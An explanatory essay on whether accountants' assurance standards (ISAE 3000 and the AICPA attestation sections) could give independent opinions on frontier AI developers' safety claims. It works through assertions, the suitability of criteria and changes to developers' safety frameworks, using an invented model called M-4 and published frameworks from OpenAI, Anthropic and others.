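# Assurance engagements on frontier AI developers' safety claims

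## What an assurance engagement is and why it is proposed for AI safety reports

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish statements about how safe their models are. A developer may report that a new model gives a novice no serious help in developing a biological weapon, or that a filter stops nearly all attempts at misuse. Such statements appear in safety reports, a loose category that includes system cards, model cards and risk reports. Many of them refer to the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

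People outside the company can rarely check these statements. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), this is because much of the relevant detail is confidential, often legitimately, and takes an expert to interpret. More disclosure would only partly help, because public documents seldom give the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether the developer softened or left out a bad result. Some developers give access to outside evaluators, but usually under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer keeps considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Without such evaluators, outsiders depend on companies' assessments of themselves.

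Accountants have long handled problems like this with assurance engagements. An independent practitioner gathers evidence about a matter, evaluates it against criteria, and reports a conclusion so that other people can rely on the result. The most familiar example is the audit of financial statements, but practitioners also report on carbon emissions, legal compliance and internal controls. It is an open question whether the same procedure would work for a developer's safety claims, and how much people could rely on the resulting opinion.

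### The five elements

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants worldwide, lists five elements of an assurance engagement in the framework it published with *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013): a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report.

Suppose a manufacturer publishes a statement of its greenhouse-gas emissions for the year. The emissions are the underlying subject matter, which is what is being measured. The criteria are the protocols that define what counts as an emission, how to measure it and how to present the total. Applying the protocols to the emissions produces the statement, which the IAASB calls subject matter information. The distinction between the emissions and the statement matters because the practitioner's conclusion usually concerns the statement. A misstatement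 is a difference between the published figure and the figure that properly applying the protocols would have produced.

The three parties are the manufacturer (the responsible party), the investors or regulators who will make decisions based on the statement (the intended users) and the practitioner, or assurer. The practitioner might gather evidence by inspecting fuel records, recalculating totals and testing the calibration of the monitoring devices. The practitioner then writes a report with a conclusion on whether the statement is free from material misstatement, meaning an error or omission that could reasonably influence the users' decisions.

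An AI safety report also fits this scheme, though less closely. The developer is the responsible party. The intended users might be businesses that build on the model, insurers, investors and policymakers. If a report has a very wide readership, the IAASB lets the assurer narrow this group to major stakeholders with significant and common interests. The underlying subject matter could be the model's behaviour under certain conditions, the operation of a safeguard, or the company's own conduct under its safety framework. The subject matter information consists of the report's statements about that subject matter, such as a statement that the model is below a danger threshold. The assurer could request test logs, access to the model, records of the release decision and interviews with staff as evidence.

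Criteria are harder to settle for AI. A manufacturer can use a recognised protocol, but Shea Brown (2026) observes in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that most criteria in AI auditing are still developed for the particular engagement, which leaves the practitioner to judge whether they are suitable.

An assurance engagement also involves a measurer or evaluator, who applies the criteria, and an engaging party, who commissions the work. A developer that tests its own model, writes the safety report and hires the assurer fills both of these roles as well as that of responsible party, which the IAASB allows. Alternatively, a regulator might commission the engagement, or a specialist laboratory might do the measuring. In every arrangement, the practitioner cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user, and the responsible party cannot be the only intended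 user.

### The international and American standards

ISAE 3000 (Revised) dates from December 2013 and applies to assurance reports dated on or after 15 December 2015. It covers assurance engagements other than audits and reviews of historical financial information, for which the IAASB has separate standards. National bodies adopt it with small changes. For example, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) keeps the definitions and updates the references to the ethics code. A competent practitioner who is not an accountant may also claim compliance with the standard, provided that the ethical and quality-control rules binding the practitioner and the firm are at least as demanding as those for accountants. This matters for AI because few of the people who know how to test a model have trained in accountancy.

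In an audit of financial statements, the subject is money, most of the information comes from the company's accounting system, and an accounting framework supplies the criteria. Under ISAE 3000, the subject may instead be a factory's capacity, a computer system or an organisation's behaviour, and the practitioner has to decide before taking the job whether the subject can be measured consistently and whether the proposed criteria are suitable. The practitioner and the client also choose between reasonable and limited assurance, which differ in how much work supports the conclusion.

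In the United States, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) issues the counterpart standards, called Statements on Standards for Attestation Engagements. AICPA (2026) describes them as applying to "nonissuers", which are broadly entities that fall outside the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's definition of an issuer of securities, or whose attestation work need not follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. When the AICPA rewrote its standards, it based the general section and the sections on examinations and reviews on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2016).

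*Proposed attestation changes*, written by AICPA staff in the Journal of Accountancy, describes three layers of American attestation standards. Section AT-C 105 applies to every engagement. The 200 series adds rules for each type of service: examination, review, or agreed-upon procedures. The 300 series adds rules for particular subjects, including financial forecasts, compliance and the controls of service companies. AI is not among the listed subjects, so an engagement on a model's behaviour would fall under Section AT-C 105 and the 200 series.

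That gap need not prevent assurance engagements. Practitioners were already providing assurance on sustainability information before the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed dedicated sections on it in February 2026. Those sections would take effect for engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023, 73% had obtained outside assurance on at least part of it, according to the Center for Audit Quality, an AICPA affiliate.

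### Who does the measuring

The greenhouse example is an attestation engagement, in which the company measures and the practitioner checks. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring and presents the result in the assurance report or alongside it. In an attestation engagement on a safety report, the developer would run its biological-weapons tests and write up the outcome. The assurer would then inspect the logs, perhaps repeat some tests, and conclude whether the write-up is right. In a direct engagement, the assurer would run the tests.

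In a direct engagement, the assurer is independent of the developer but not of the findings, because it produced them. The IAASB accepts this on condition that the practitioner gathers evidence of similar quantity and quality to that of an attestation engagement. In its greenhouse gas example, the practitioner would, where relevant, calibrate the monitoring devices or test a calibration done by others, whereas someone who only compiles an emissions statement would not test the devices. In AI, the closest equivalent to a monitoring device is probably the evaluation itself, meaning its tasks, its scoring method and the effort put into drawing out the model's abilities. If so, an outside laboratory that runs a benchmark and reports the score has done a compilation, and would also have to examine the evaluation before calling the result assurance.

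If the assurer did the measuring, the developer cannot later turn the engagement into an attestation by attaching a statement that accepts responsibility for the results. A developer can, however, have one outside firm measure and another attest, since the standard only requires that someone other than the assurer do the measuring. This division might suit AI well because, as Brown notes, the firms best placed to do the technical work often lack deep training in assurance, and firms with that training often lack the technical expertise.

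The American standards did not include direct engagements at first. The board had deliberately left out parts of ISAE 3000, including examinations without a written assertion from the responsible party, and EY (2018) argued against any closer alignment in a comment letter. The board nevertheless added direct examinations in September 2020, effective for reports dated from 15 June 2022 (Hepp, Reinstein and Weirich, *A Review of AT-C Sections 205 and 206*).

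### Testing, certification and consulting

Much of what people loosely call an AI audit is other work, most commonly model evaluation. Brown places testing, evaluation, verification and validation one layer below assurance, with testers working directly on the system and an assurer then applying professional judgment to the evidence and issuing an opinion. Test results can be used as evidence for an assurance report, but they are not an assurance report themselves. The IAASB expects a practitioner who reports on non-assurance work to avoid using the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately.

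Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 also differs from an assurance engagement. This international standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles, risk processes and documentation. A certificate shows that the organisation's system meets those requirements, but not how any given model behaves. In Brown's example, a company with excellent governance documents may still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for auditing such management systems. According to Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article by practising auditors, it neither covers individual AI systems nor aligns with ISAE 3000. An assurance engagement can also have a process as its subject, such as whether a developer followed its safety framework last year, but it differs from certification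 in giving particular users a conclusion on a particular claim.

Unlike assurance, consulting is generally for the client's use alone. A consultant finds facts, weighs options and recommends actions within a scope agreed with the client. A firm that a developer hires to attack its model and suggest fixes is consulting, however thorough the attack. Agreed-upon procedures fall between assurance and consulting. The practitioner carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the factual findings, but draws no conclusion from them. These boundaries cause enough trouble in practice that the AICPA issued guidance on when an accountant hired for a third-party assessment must follow the attestation standards and when the consulting standards may apply, as reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Issues Guidance on Performing Third-Party Attestations* (2021).

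### The argument for using the standards

The case for applying these standards to AI safety reports rests on five premises.

1. A developer can state its safety claim as an assertion. The AICPA definition, reprinted in O'Reilly's *Appendix B Definitions of Terms*, is a declaration about whether the subject matter, or the information about it, accords with the criteria.
2. Suitable criteria exist for measuring the claim.
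3. The assurer can obtain the evidence.
4. An assurer is available who is both competent and independent of the developer.
5. The resulting report would inform the people who read it.

If all five premises hold for a claim, a practitioner could give an opinion on it under existing rules. The premises follow fairly closely the conditions that the IAASB sets for accepting any engagement. If one of those conditions is not met and the parties cannot fix it, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires it, in which case the report must not cite the standard. So a single false premise is enough to prevent an engagement on that claim.

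A lack of suitable criteria need not rule out every engagement with the same developer. Where suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the practitioner may report on that aspect alone, making clear if necessary that the report does not cover the whole. A developer might therefore obtain an opinion on how its misuse filter performed in a defined test, even if nobody could give one on whether the model is safe. But such selection makes the fifth premise less certain. The IAASB tells practitioners to consider which matters the engagement will exclude and why, whether a company has more significant programmes with worse outcomes that it is not reporting on, and whether the client intends to use the practitioner's name inappropriately. An accurate opinion on a minor safeguard, printed at the front of a long safety report, could leave readers worse informed than no opinion.

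Brown makes the most direct case that the standards are ready. He argues that rules on independence, evidence, report structure and audit firms' internal quality have existed for decades, and that people in AI policy waste effort by deriving them again. He partly accepts the objection that AI systems are dynamic and complex in a way that balance sheets are not, but replies that an audit relies on the relation between a claim, the evidence and an independent opinion, whatever the claim is about. As proof of concept, he cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which very large online platforms undergo independent audits using a method benchmarked to ISAE 3000. By his account, the auditors coped with procedural questions but struggled with the behaviour of algorithms, for which there were few criteria.

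Brown has a commercial interest in the answer. He founded and runs BABL AI, which sells audits under ISAE 3000 and which, he writes, took part in the lobbying that pushed the European Commission towards that standard. His point about structure still holds when checked against the standard, which sets out the roles, the duties and the form of the report. The problem is how much he classes as content. He names three gaps: criteria for technical claims, guidance on applying ideas such as sufficient evidence to systems whose outputs vary from run to run, and practitioners who combine technical with assurance skills. These gaps directly affect the second, third and fourth premises. Brown expects the profession to close them as it did in environmental and cybersecurity work. That is a reasonable hope, but the precedents alone do not show that the behaviour of a frontier model will be as tractable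 as emissions were.

Brundage and colleagues also borrow from financial auditing, but they want a body to oversee the auditors and ways of paying them that reduce their dependence on the developer. They also want continuous monitoring, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. An ISAE 3000 conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period of the engagement and gives no opinion on whether the process will keep working afterwards.

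## Turning safety statements into assertions an assurer can examine

A safety report mixes test scores, descriptions of safeguards, promises and reassurance, often within one paragraph. An assurer cannot give an opinion on all of that at once. Someone has to pick out a claim, state what it covers and vouch for it. In accounting, management does this, and the resulting statement is called an assertion.

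### Why management has to own the claim

Suppose a developer reports that its misuse filter screened every request in June. The underlying subject matter is the filter's operation, while the subject matter information and management's assertion about it are often the same sentence. The IAASB gives "ABC's internal control operated effectively in terms of XYZ criteria during the period" as an example of subject matter information, and a manager who signs that sentence has made an assertion. Distinguishing the filter's operation from the developer's statement about it is still useful, because the filter can fail for a week and the developer can report the failure accurately.

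Management must take responsibility for the claim, partly because whoever measures something must have a reasonable basis for the result. An outside check does not replace the company's own processes, so a developer should not publish a number it has never verified and leave the assurer to check it. Making management responsible also keeps the assurer from writing a claim and then reviewing its own work. A false statement signed by a manager may also bring legal liability.

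An assertion can be short. Under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AT Section 101*, management may give it in a narrative, a schedule or a letter to the practitioner, as long as it identifies what management is presenting and the date or period. A sentence such as "our classifiers stop nearly all misuse" gives no date or period.

Written representations are statements that management makes to the practitioner, normally in a letter near the end of the work. The IAASB requires the practitioner to request two. In one, the company confirms that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. In the other, it confirms the measurement and that the result reflects everything relevant. The practitioner can ask for more, such as a statement that the assumptions behind important estimates are reasonable. For an AI developer, I expect the most useful addition would be a statement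 that it has disclosed every run of an evaluation, including abandoned ones, because a published score doesn't show whether any runs were discarded.

Senior managers or board members ordinarily sign the representations, and the practitioner has to consider whether they are well informed. That could be awkward in an AI company, where the engineer who ran the evaluation may know far more about it than the executive who signs. The practitioner needs the representations, but they don't prove much by themselves, so the practitioner must gather just as much other evidence as without them. A refusal to sign does count as evidence, though.

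### When management will not sign

Under ISAE 3000, a refusal does not automatically end the engagement. The practitioner discusses it with the developer, reconsiders the integrity of the people who refused and how far to trust their other statements, and then decides how the refusal affects the conclusion. If there isn't enough evidence, the options are to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one (a disclaimer) or withdraw. AT-C 205, the American section on assertion-based examinations, is stricter and requires the practitioner to withdraw if the developer hired them and then refuses to provide a written assertion, as Hepp and colleagues explain.

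The rules differ when someone other than the developer commissions the work. Suppose an insurer hires a practitioner to examine a published safety report, and the developer, which never agreed to the examination, will not sign a representation letter. Under the American standards, the practitioner tries to get oral answers instead, discloses the missing letter and restricts the report to the insurer's use. If the developer also refuses to give oral answers, the practitioner may have to withdraw. The IAASB describes a similar case and warns that the practitioner may not get the evidence. So outsiders cannot easily use an assurance engagement to check an unwilling developer, unless a law or contract obliges it to cooperate.

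### Examinations without an assertion

AT-C 206, the section on direct examinations, removes the need for an assertion. The practitioner measures the subject matter, and the developer only has to acknowledge responsibility for it. The practitioner still requests written representations and must find out why the developer has not itself measured the subject matter or, if it has, why it does not intend to provide an assertion.

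Direct examinations were meant for companies without the in-house expertise to measure a complex new subject, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *‘Direct examination’ engagement created by SSAE No. 21* (2020). A frontier developer testing its own model hardly fits that description, but it might lack a particular skill, such as the virology needed to judge a biological-weapons test, and a direct examination would then make sense. A request for one is more worrying when the developer has run the tests and knows the results but would rather not vouch for them.

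In its 2018 letter, EY argued that if the American board relaxed the rule on assertions, practitioners should have to obtain, not merely request, a representation that the company takes responsibility for the subject matter meeting the criteria. Practitioners who could not obtain it should withdraw or disclaim an opinion. An AI developer commits itself to much more by stating that its model meets the criteria than by acknowledging responsibility for the model, because the first statement could turn out to be false.

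Practitioners also cannot use AT-C 206 for every subject. *AT-C 206 Direct Examination Engagements*, a chapter in a Wiley guide to American auditing standards, lists five sections that require an assertion-based examination, including the one on compliance attestation. An examination of a developer's compliance with a safety law would therefore probably need an assertion. It is less clear whether an examination of compliance with a voluntary safety framework would need one.

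### Five kinds of safety claim

Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, distinguishes nine types of claim in developers' public documents. A coarser division, by what an assurer would have to examine, gives five: records of tests, the operation of a safeguard over a period, conformity with the developer's own framework, judgements of risk, and forecasts. The following example, which is invented, covers all but forecasts. A developer publishes a safety report on a model called M-4, with these statements:

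- (A) M-4 solved 12 of 40 cyber tasks, below our threshold of 20.
- (B) Our misuse classifier ran from January to June and blocked at least 99% of disallowed requests.
- (C) We followed our safety framework.
- (D) The catastrophic risk from M-4 is low.

**Records of tests.** OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, promises to publish this kind of material in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. As Samadi reports, the promise covers the scope of testing and the capability evaluations for each category of risk that OpenAI tracks. An assurer can examine a test record as written if it identifies the model version, the conditions and the scoring rule. Claim A does not, so management might rewrite it:

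> Between 3 and 7 November 2025, the version of M-4 that we released on 1 December made one attempt at each of the 40 tasks in suite 2.3, using the tools in Annex 1. It solved 12. Our framework sets the threshold at 20.

The number of attempts allowed at each task could decide whether an accurate count puts M-4 over the threshold. Suppose M-4 has a 10% chance, on each attempt, of solving each of the 14 tasks it failed. Given ten independent attempts at one of these tasks, it would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. On average it would solve about nine more tasks and reach 21, which is over the threshold.

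The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board has proposed a method that would help assurers examine such an assertion in parts. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026), practitioners would often assess the risk of error separately for characteristics such as existence, completeness, accuracy, classification and presentation. For claim A, they would ask whether the runs took place, whether the count includes all of them, whether the scoring was right, what counted as a solution and whether the report compares the result with the correct threshold. The proposal, which is not final, drew 23 responses, according to the AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026).

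**Operation of a safeguard.** OpenAI also promises information about its safeguards for models beyond its "High" capability threshold. A description of a safeguard is not yet a claim that it worked throughout a period, which is generally harder to establish than a fact about a single date. Claim B does make such a claim, but it needs splitting in two. One part is about whether the classifier was running:

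> From 1 January to 30 June 2026, classifier version 3 screened every request to M-4, apart from the interruptions listed in Annex 2.

If those interruptions kept the classifier off for two of the period's 181 days and traffic was spread evenly, the classifier missed 1.1% of disallowed requests. Claim B would then be false even if it made no mistakes on the other 179 days.

The 99% is harder to state, because the developer does not know how many disallowed requests got through unnoticed. It could label a random sample of traffic. But if one request in 10,000 is disallowed, a sample of 100,000 contains only about ten. Even with no misses, it takes 299 disallowed requests to support a rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05), and finding that many would mean labelling about three million requests. The developer would probably assert something narrower:

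> In each month from January to June 2026, classifier version 3 blocked at least 99% of the 500 disallowed requests in test set 7.

An assurer could examine this, but it is a weaker claim than B because people trying to get past the classifier will use requests that are not in test set 7.

**Conformity with the developer's framework.** Some framework rules are definite enough to check. OpenAI's, for example, requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach the High threshold, and during development as well for those that reach "Critical". Claim C is too broad to examine as written, since a framework also contains aims and background, and parts of it may be too vague to test. Management would have to list the requirements it means:

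> From 1 November 2025 to 30 June 2026, we met requirements 1 to 14 of version 3 of our framework when we tested, released and monitored M-4. Annex 3 lists these requirements.

The company would first have to check its own compliance. The PCAOB's *AT Section 601* allows a practitioner to examine compliance only if the responsible party accepts responsibility for it and evaluates it, and if enough evidence exists, or could exist, to support that evaluation. Management also cannot claim only "substantial compliance", which the IAASB rejects as an inadequate description because it may mislead readers.

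Now suppose the company missed requirement 9, a material lapse, and management adds "except for requirement 9" to its assertion. The assertion is now true, but the company ordinarily still does not get a clean opinion. Under AT-C 205, a qualified or adverse opinion addresses the subject matter even if management discloses the problem in its assertion. ISAE 3000 has a similar rule, except where the terms of the engagement specifically require a conclusion on management's statement. The practitioner may then give a clean conclusion but must add a paragraph drawing attention to the disclosed failure.

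**Judgements of risk.** Nobody could examine claim D as written, because it has no date and no definition of "low" or "catastrophic". Real risk reports offer more to work with. Those of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out threat models, capabilities and mitigations as well as an overall judgement of the remaining risk, according to Samadi. An assurer could examine some of the supporting claims, and management could rewrite D as a record of how it reached its judgement:

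> On 24 November 2025, our safety board judged the catastrophic risk from releasing M-4 to be "low", as section 6 of our framework defines it. The board had the evidence in Annex 4, which includes every dangerous-capability evaluation of M-4 completed by that date.

The assurer could check the minutes and look for evaluations missing from the annex. But the board could have followed every step and still been wrong about the risk. If the developer printed the assurer's opinion under the heading "Catastrophic risk: low", many readers would take it as support for the board's judgement that the risk is low.

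A developer might also make a forecast, such as that its next model is unlikely to cross a danger threshold within six months. ISAE 3000 does not exclude information about the future, though the IAASB expects the evidence for it to be less objective than evidence about the past. The assurer cannot check an outcome that has not happened, but might be able to examine whether the developer applied its stated method and assumptions.

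Promises are easier to turn into assertions, because an assurer can later examine whether they were kept. OpenAI's promise to publish test results is not evidence about any particular release, but after a year OpenAI could assert that it had published what it promised for every major deployment. That would be a claim of conformity. OpenAI would first need to define "major", which Samadi notes is still partly an internal company decision.

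### Selective assertion

All of these rewrites made the claims narrower, so a critic could object that developers will assert only what is easy to prove. The invented developer could drop D, leave out C because of the missed requirement, and obtain an opinion on A alone. That opinion could be correct but of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on M-4. Even the rewritten claim A doesn't state the threat it addresses or the decision that depends on it, both of which are part of Samadi's test for an audit-ready claim.

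The incentive is real, but the assurer is not free to accept whatever scope the developer offers. The assurer has to ask what the developer left out and why, who chose the criteria, and how much room for bias they leave. The IAASB regards an engagement as more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose the criteria. Criteria that a company designs for the engagement are unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report. An omission can also be a misstatement. Claim A could fail despite being literally true if M-4 had crossed the threshold on two earlier test suites and the developer reported only the third.

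The practitioner must also read the rest of any document that contains the opinion. If the safety report states elsewhere that M-4 "has no dangerous cyber capabilities", and this is materially inconsistent with the narrow result in A, the practitioner must raise it with the developer. If the developer will not correct it, the practitioner can describe the inconsistency in the assurance report, withhold that report or withdraw from the engagement. The developer also cannot drop a claim partway through the engagement because the evidence looks bad. The practitioner may agree to new terms only with reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence already obtained.

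These rules deal better with misleading claims than with omitted ones. A practitioner cannot make a developer assert C or D, and one who finds the scope too narrow can only decline the work. The developer may then find a more accommodating firm or publish without an opinion. The IAASB notes that laws, particularly in the public sector, may already require a practitioner to report directly to a minister, the legislature or the public if the organisation tries to limit the scope. A law on AI could go further and fix the list of assertions in advance, but whoever drew up the list would have to guess which claims will matter for models that do not yet exist.

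## The criteria a safety claim is measured against

In the running example, the developer compares M-4's score with a threshold of 20 tasks (claim A) and its own conduct with 14 numbered requirements (claim C). The threshold and the requirements are criteria, and the developer wrote them all. The choice of criteria can decide the result. The IAASB illustrates this with customer satisfaction. One company might count the complaints it resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases in the three months after a first purchase. Both counts can be accurate and still suggest different levels of satisfaction among the same customers.

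### When criteria are suitable

Suitable criteria, without which a practitioner must normally decline the engagement, have five properties:

- Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions.
- Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliable criteria let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances.
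- Neutral criteria produce information that is free from bias.
- Understandable criteria produce information that the users can understand.

Practitioners judge how much each property matters in a given engagement. Claim A, as the developer first worded it, raises problems with several of these properties. A threshold of "20 of 40 tasks" is unreliable if nobody has fixed the number of attempts, because two practitioners could reach opposite results. The criteria are incomplete if the developer may leave out abandoned runs, and they are not neutral if the developer set the threshold after seeing the score. Their relevance is doubtful unless someone has shown why solving 20 tasks would make a model dangerous.

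A developer cannot avoid these problems by asking for limited assurance, the lower of the two levels, because criteria that are unsuitable at one level are unsuitable at the other. A practitioner who discovers that the criteria are unsuitable only after starting work must consider withdrawing, and otherwise must issue a qualified or adverse conclusion or disclaim a conclusion.

The intended users also need access to the criteria. This is awkward for tests of dangerous capabilities, since publishing the questions in a biological-weapons test could help an attacker and would let developers train their models on them. But users may not need the questions if the developer publishes the scoring rule, the number of attempts, the threshold and a description of what the questions cover, and shows the questions only to the assurer. The IAASB also accepts criteria that only the intended users can see,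 such as the terms of a contract, if the assurance report alerts readers to this. That might work for a report to a regulator, but not for one the public is supposed to rely on.

### Public standards as criteria

Practitioners may presume that criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them, unless something indicates otherwise. The same goes for criteria from a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent due process, as long as they are relevant to the users' needs. The IAASB calls these established criteria. Criteria can also come from a journal article, a trade group or a commercial vendor, or the company can write them for the engagement. In that last case, the users or the party commissioning the work would ideally acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. If they don't, the practitioner may have to examine the criteria more closely and tell readers more about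 them.

For AI safety, the strongest candidate for established criteria is probably the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code, which obliges it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. Independent experts led the drafting, which helps with neutrality, and the chapter is relevant to a regulator. Reliability is more of a problem, because signatories define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. An assurer could probably establish whether a framework has all the required parts, but would then have to measure the model against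 thresholds that the developer chose.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023, is less suitable. It is voluntary guidance for organisations of every kind, arranged under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It is neutral and fairly easy to understand, but it sets no risk tolerance, so two practitioners could easily disagree about whether a developer had measured its risks well enough. A developer could follow all of it and still release a model that many people would consider too dangerous. Someone would have to turn its general outcomes into specific tests before it could be used in an engagement, and those tests would be the actual criteria.

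AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for agents, published it in 2025. Its requirements are more specific than NIST's, which should make results more consistent. They are most relevant to a business deciding whether to buy an agent, and less relevant to a policymaker who wants to know whether a new model crosses a danger threshold. The standard's neutrality is uncertain, because any income from certification would give the company a reason to keep the requirements easy to meet, while any exposure to insurance claims would give it a reason to keep them strict. A practitioner would have to look at how the company develops the standard before presuming that it is suitable.

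### What accountants have supplied

In 2025, the AICPA and CPA Canada published a report on AI assurance. *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Sibayan, 2025) says the report defined assurance over AI systems and identified opportunities for accountants to provide it. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* quotes the report's advice that accountants should take an active role in shaping the criteria. The report also expected that teams led by accountants would sometimes need data scientists or AI engineers. A year later, the California accountants' society, CalCPA (2026), still described the criteria and assessment methods for AI as developing, although it called the profession's licensing, ethics and quality rules a "plug-and-play framework".

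Much of the demand for AI assurance comes from companies that are used to SOC reports, in which accountants report on a service provider's controls. In National Law Review's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*, CPA Canada's Melissa Robertson says that most organisations already rely on these reports and that major players now want the same level of assurance for AI. For a SOC 2 report, the accountant tests controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. These criteria would suit a claim about who can access a model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy, but they don't cover how much the model would help someone trying to make a weapon.

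Sensiba, an accounting firm, acknowledges in *AI Accuracy* that traditional SOC reports do not validate a model's logic or bias. It sells agreed-upon procedures engagements instead. These end without a conclusion, so nobody has to decide what result would be good enough.

### Developers' own frameworks

That leaves the developer's own framework, which safety reports already refer to. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Most of the researchers were at SaferAI, which rates AI developers' risk management. The team adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers scored the frameworks on each criterion from 0%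 (no mention) to 100%, and two more reviewed the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere came last with 8%. A developer that matched the best score any developer achieved on each criterion would score 54% using the same weights, three times the median.

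The researchers checked whether a commitment was there, not whether it was any good, and they describe their benchmark as aspirational, so their scores don't measure suitability. A framework that scored 8% might still contain a requirement precise enough for an assurer to examine. The researchers also had to use judgement despite detailed checklists, and SaferAI had helped to write one of the twelve frameworks, G42's, which came third.

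The detailed results are more useful for judging suitability. Ten of the twelve developers scored 50% or more for having a defined protocol for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model, so requirements about who decides, and on what basis, may provide reliable criteria. All twelve scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk they would accept. Nine scored zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, which is a problem of completeness. An assurer could find that one of these developers had met every requirement in its framework even though the model posed a danger the framework didn't cover.

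Some frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors. Meta's threshold, for example, applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario. If a rival released an equally dangerous model first, Meta's model could fall below the threshold without changing, so an assurer would also need to know what rival models can do.

### "Appropriate safeguards"

Suppose requirement 5 in claim C reads "We apply appropriate safeguards before releasing a model", and the developer released M-4 with only a misuse classifier. One practitioner might accept this because M-4 scored below the cyber threshold. Another might also expect protection against theft of the weights. Both readings fit the wording, so the criterion fails on reliability. If management decides what "appropriate" means whenever there is a dispute, it also fails on neutrality. The IAASB says that vague descriptions of expectations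 are not suitable criteria.

Accounting rules also contain many terms that require judgement, and criteria only have to produce reasonably consistent results. But accountants can draw on guidance and decades of practice to narrow down what those terms mean, and there is much less of both in frontier AI safety.

The developer could define the term, for instance as a classifier that blocks at least 95% of the requests in test set 7, together with a list of security controls. It would have to do this before the release, because otherwise it could fit the definition to whatever safeguards M-4 had. Or, as with claim D, it could assert only that its safety board had recorded reasons for its judgement. Two practitioners would probably agree on whether that record exists.

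Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains both definite and indefinite requirements. It commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, giving the unredacted version to at least 200 employees and logging every change to the policy, all of which an assurer could readily test. It also recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that, for example, their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic admits that one party's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and its Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy when judgement is needed. Perhaps for these reasons, the outside compliance review that Anthropic promises about once a year will focus on procedure, not substantive outcomes.

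Permissive wording causes a different problem. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's framework of February 2025 committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and that xAI changed this to "we may notify" in the August version. A claim to have followed the new wording is true whatever xAI does, so an assurance opinion on that claim would be worthless.

### When the framework changes mid-period

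Claim C covers November 2025 to June 2026 and names version 3 of the framework. Suppose requirement 7 of that version is to retest the misuse classifier every month, and the developer skips the February test. On 1 March it publishes version 4, which requires a test only once a quarter.

Management could split the period at 1 March and measure each part against the version then in force, which would keep the February lapse visible. Using version 3 for all eight months would make the months comparable but would test the developer against a rule it had since dropped. Applying version 4 to the whole period would hide the lapse, so the assurer should reject that option as misleading. Even with a split period, the assurance report would need to explain what changed, because readers told only that a developer "followed its framework" will assume there was one framework.

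Something similar happened at Anthropic in 2024. On its public page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval set by the first version. The second version, which took effect that October, extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said was to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Under the new rule, the late evaluations would have been months early. Readers can see this only because Anthropic disclosed both the lapse and the change.

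Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, is a harder case because it rewrote the whole policy. Under the previous version, the company had committed to safeguards that would bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic expects to achieve alone from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The rewrite also added regular risk reports and a roadmap of public safety goals, though Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

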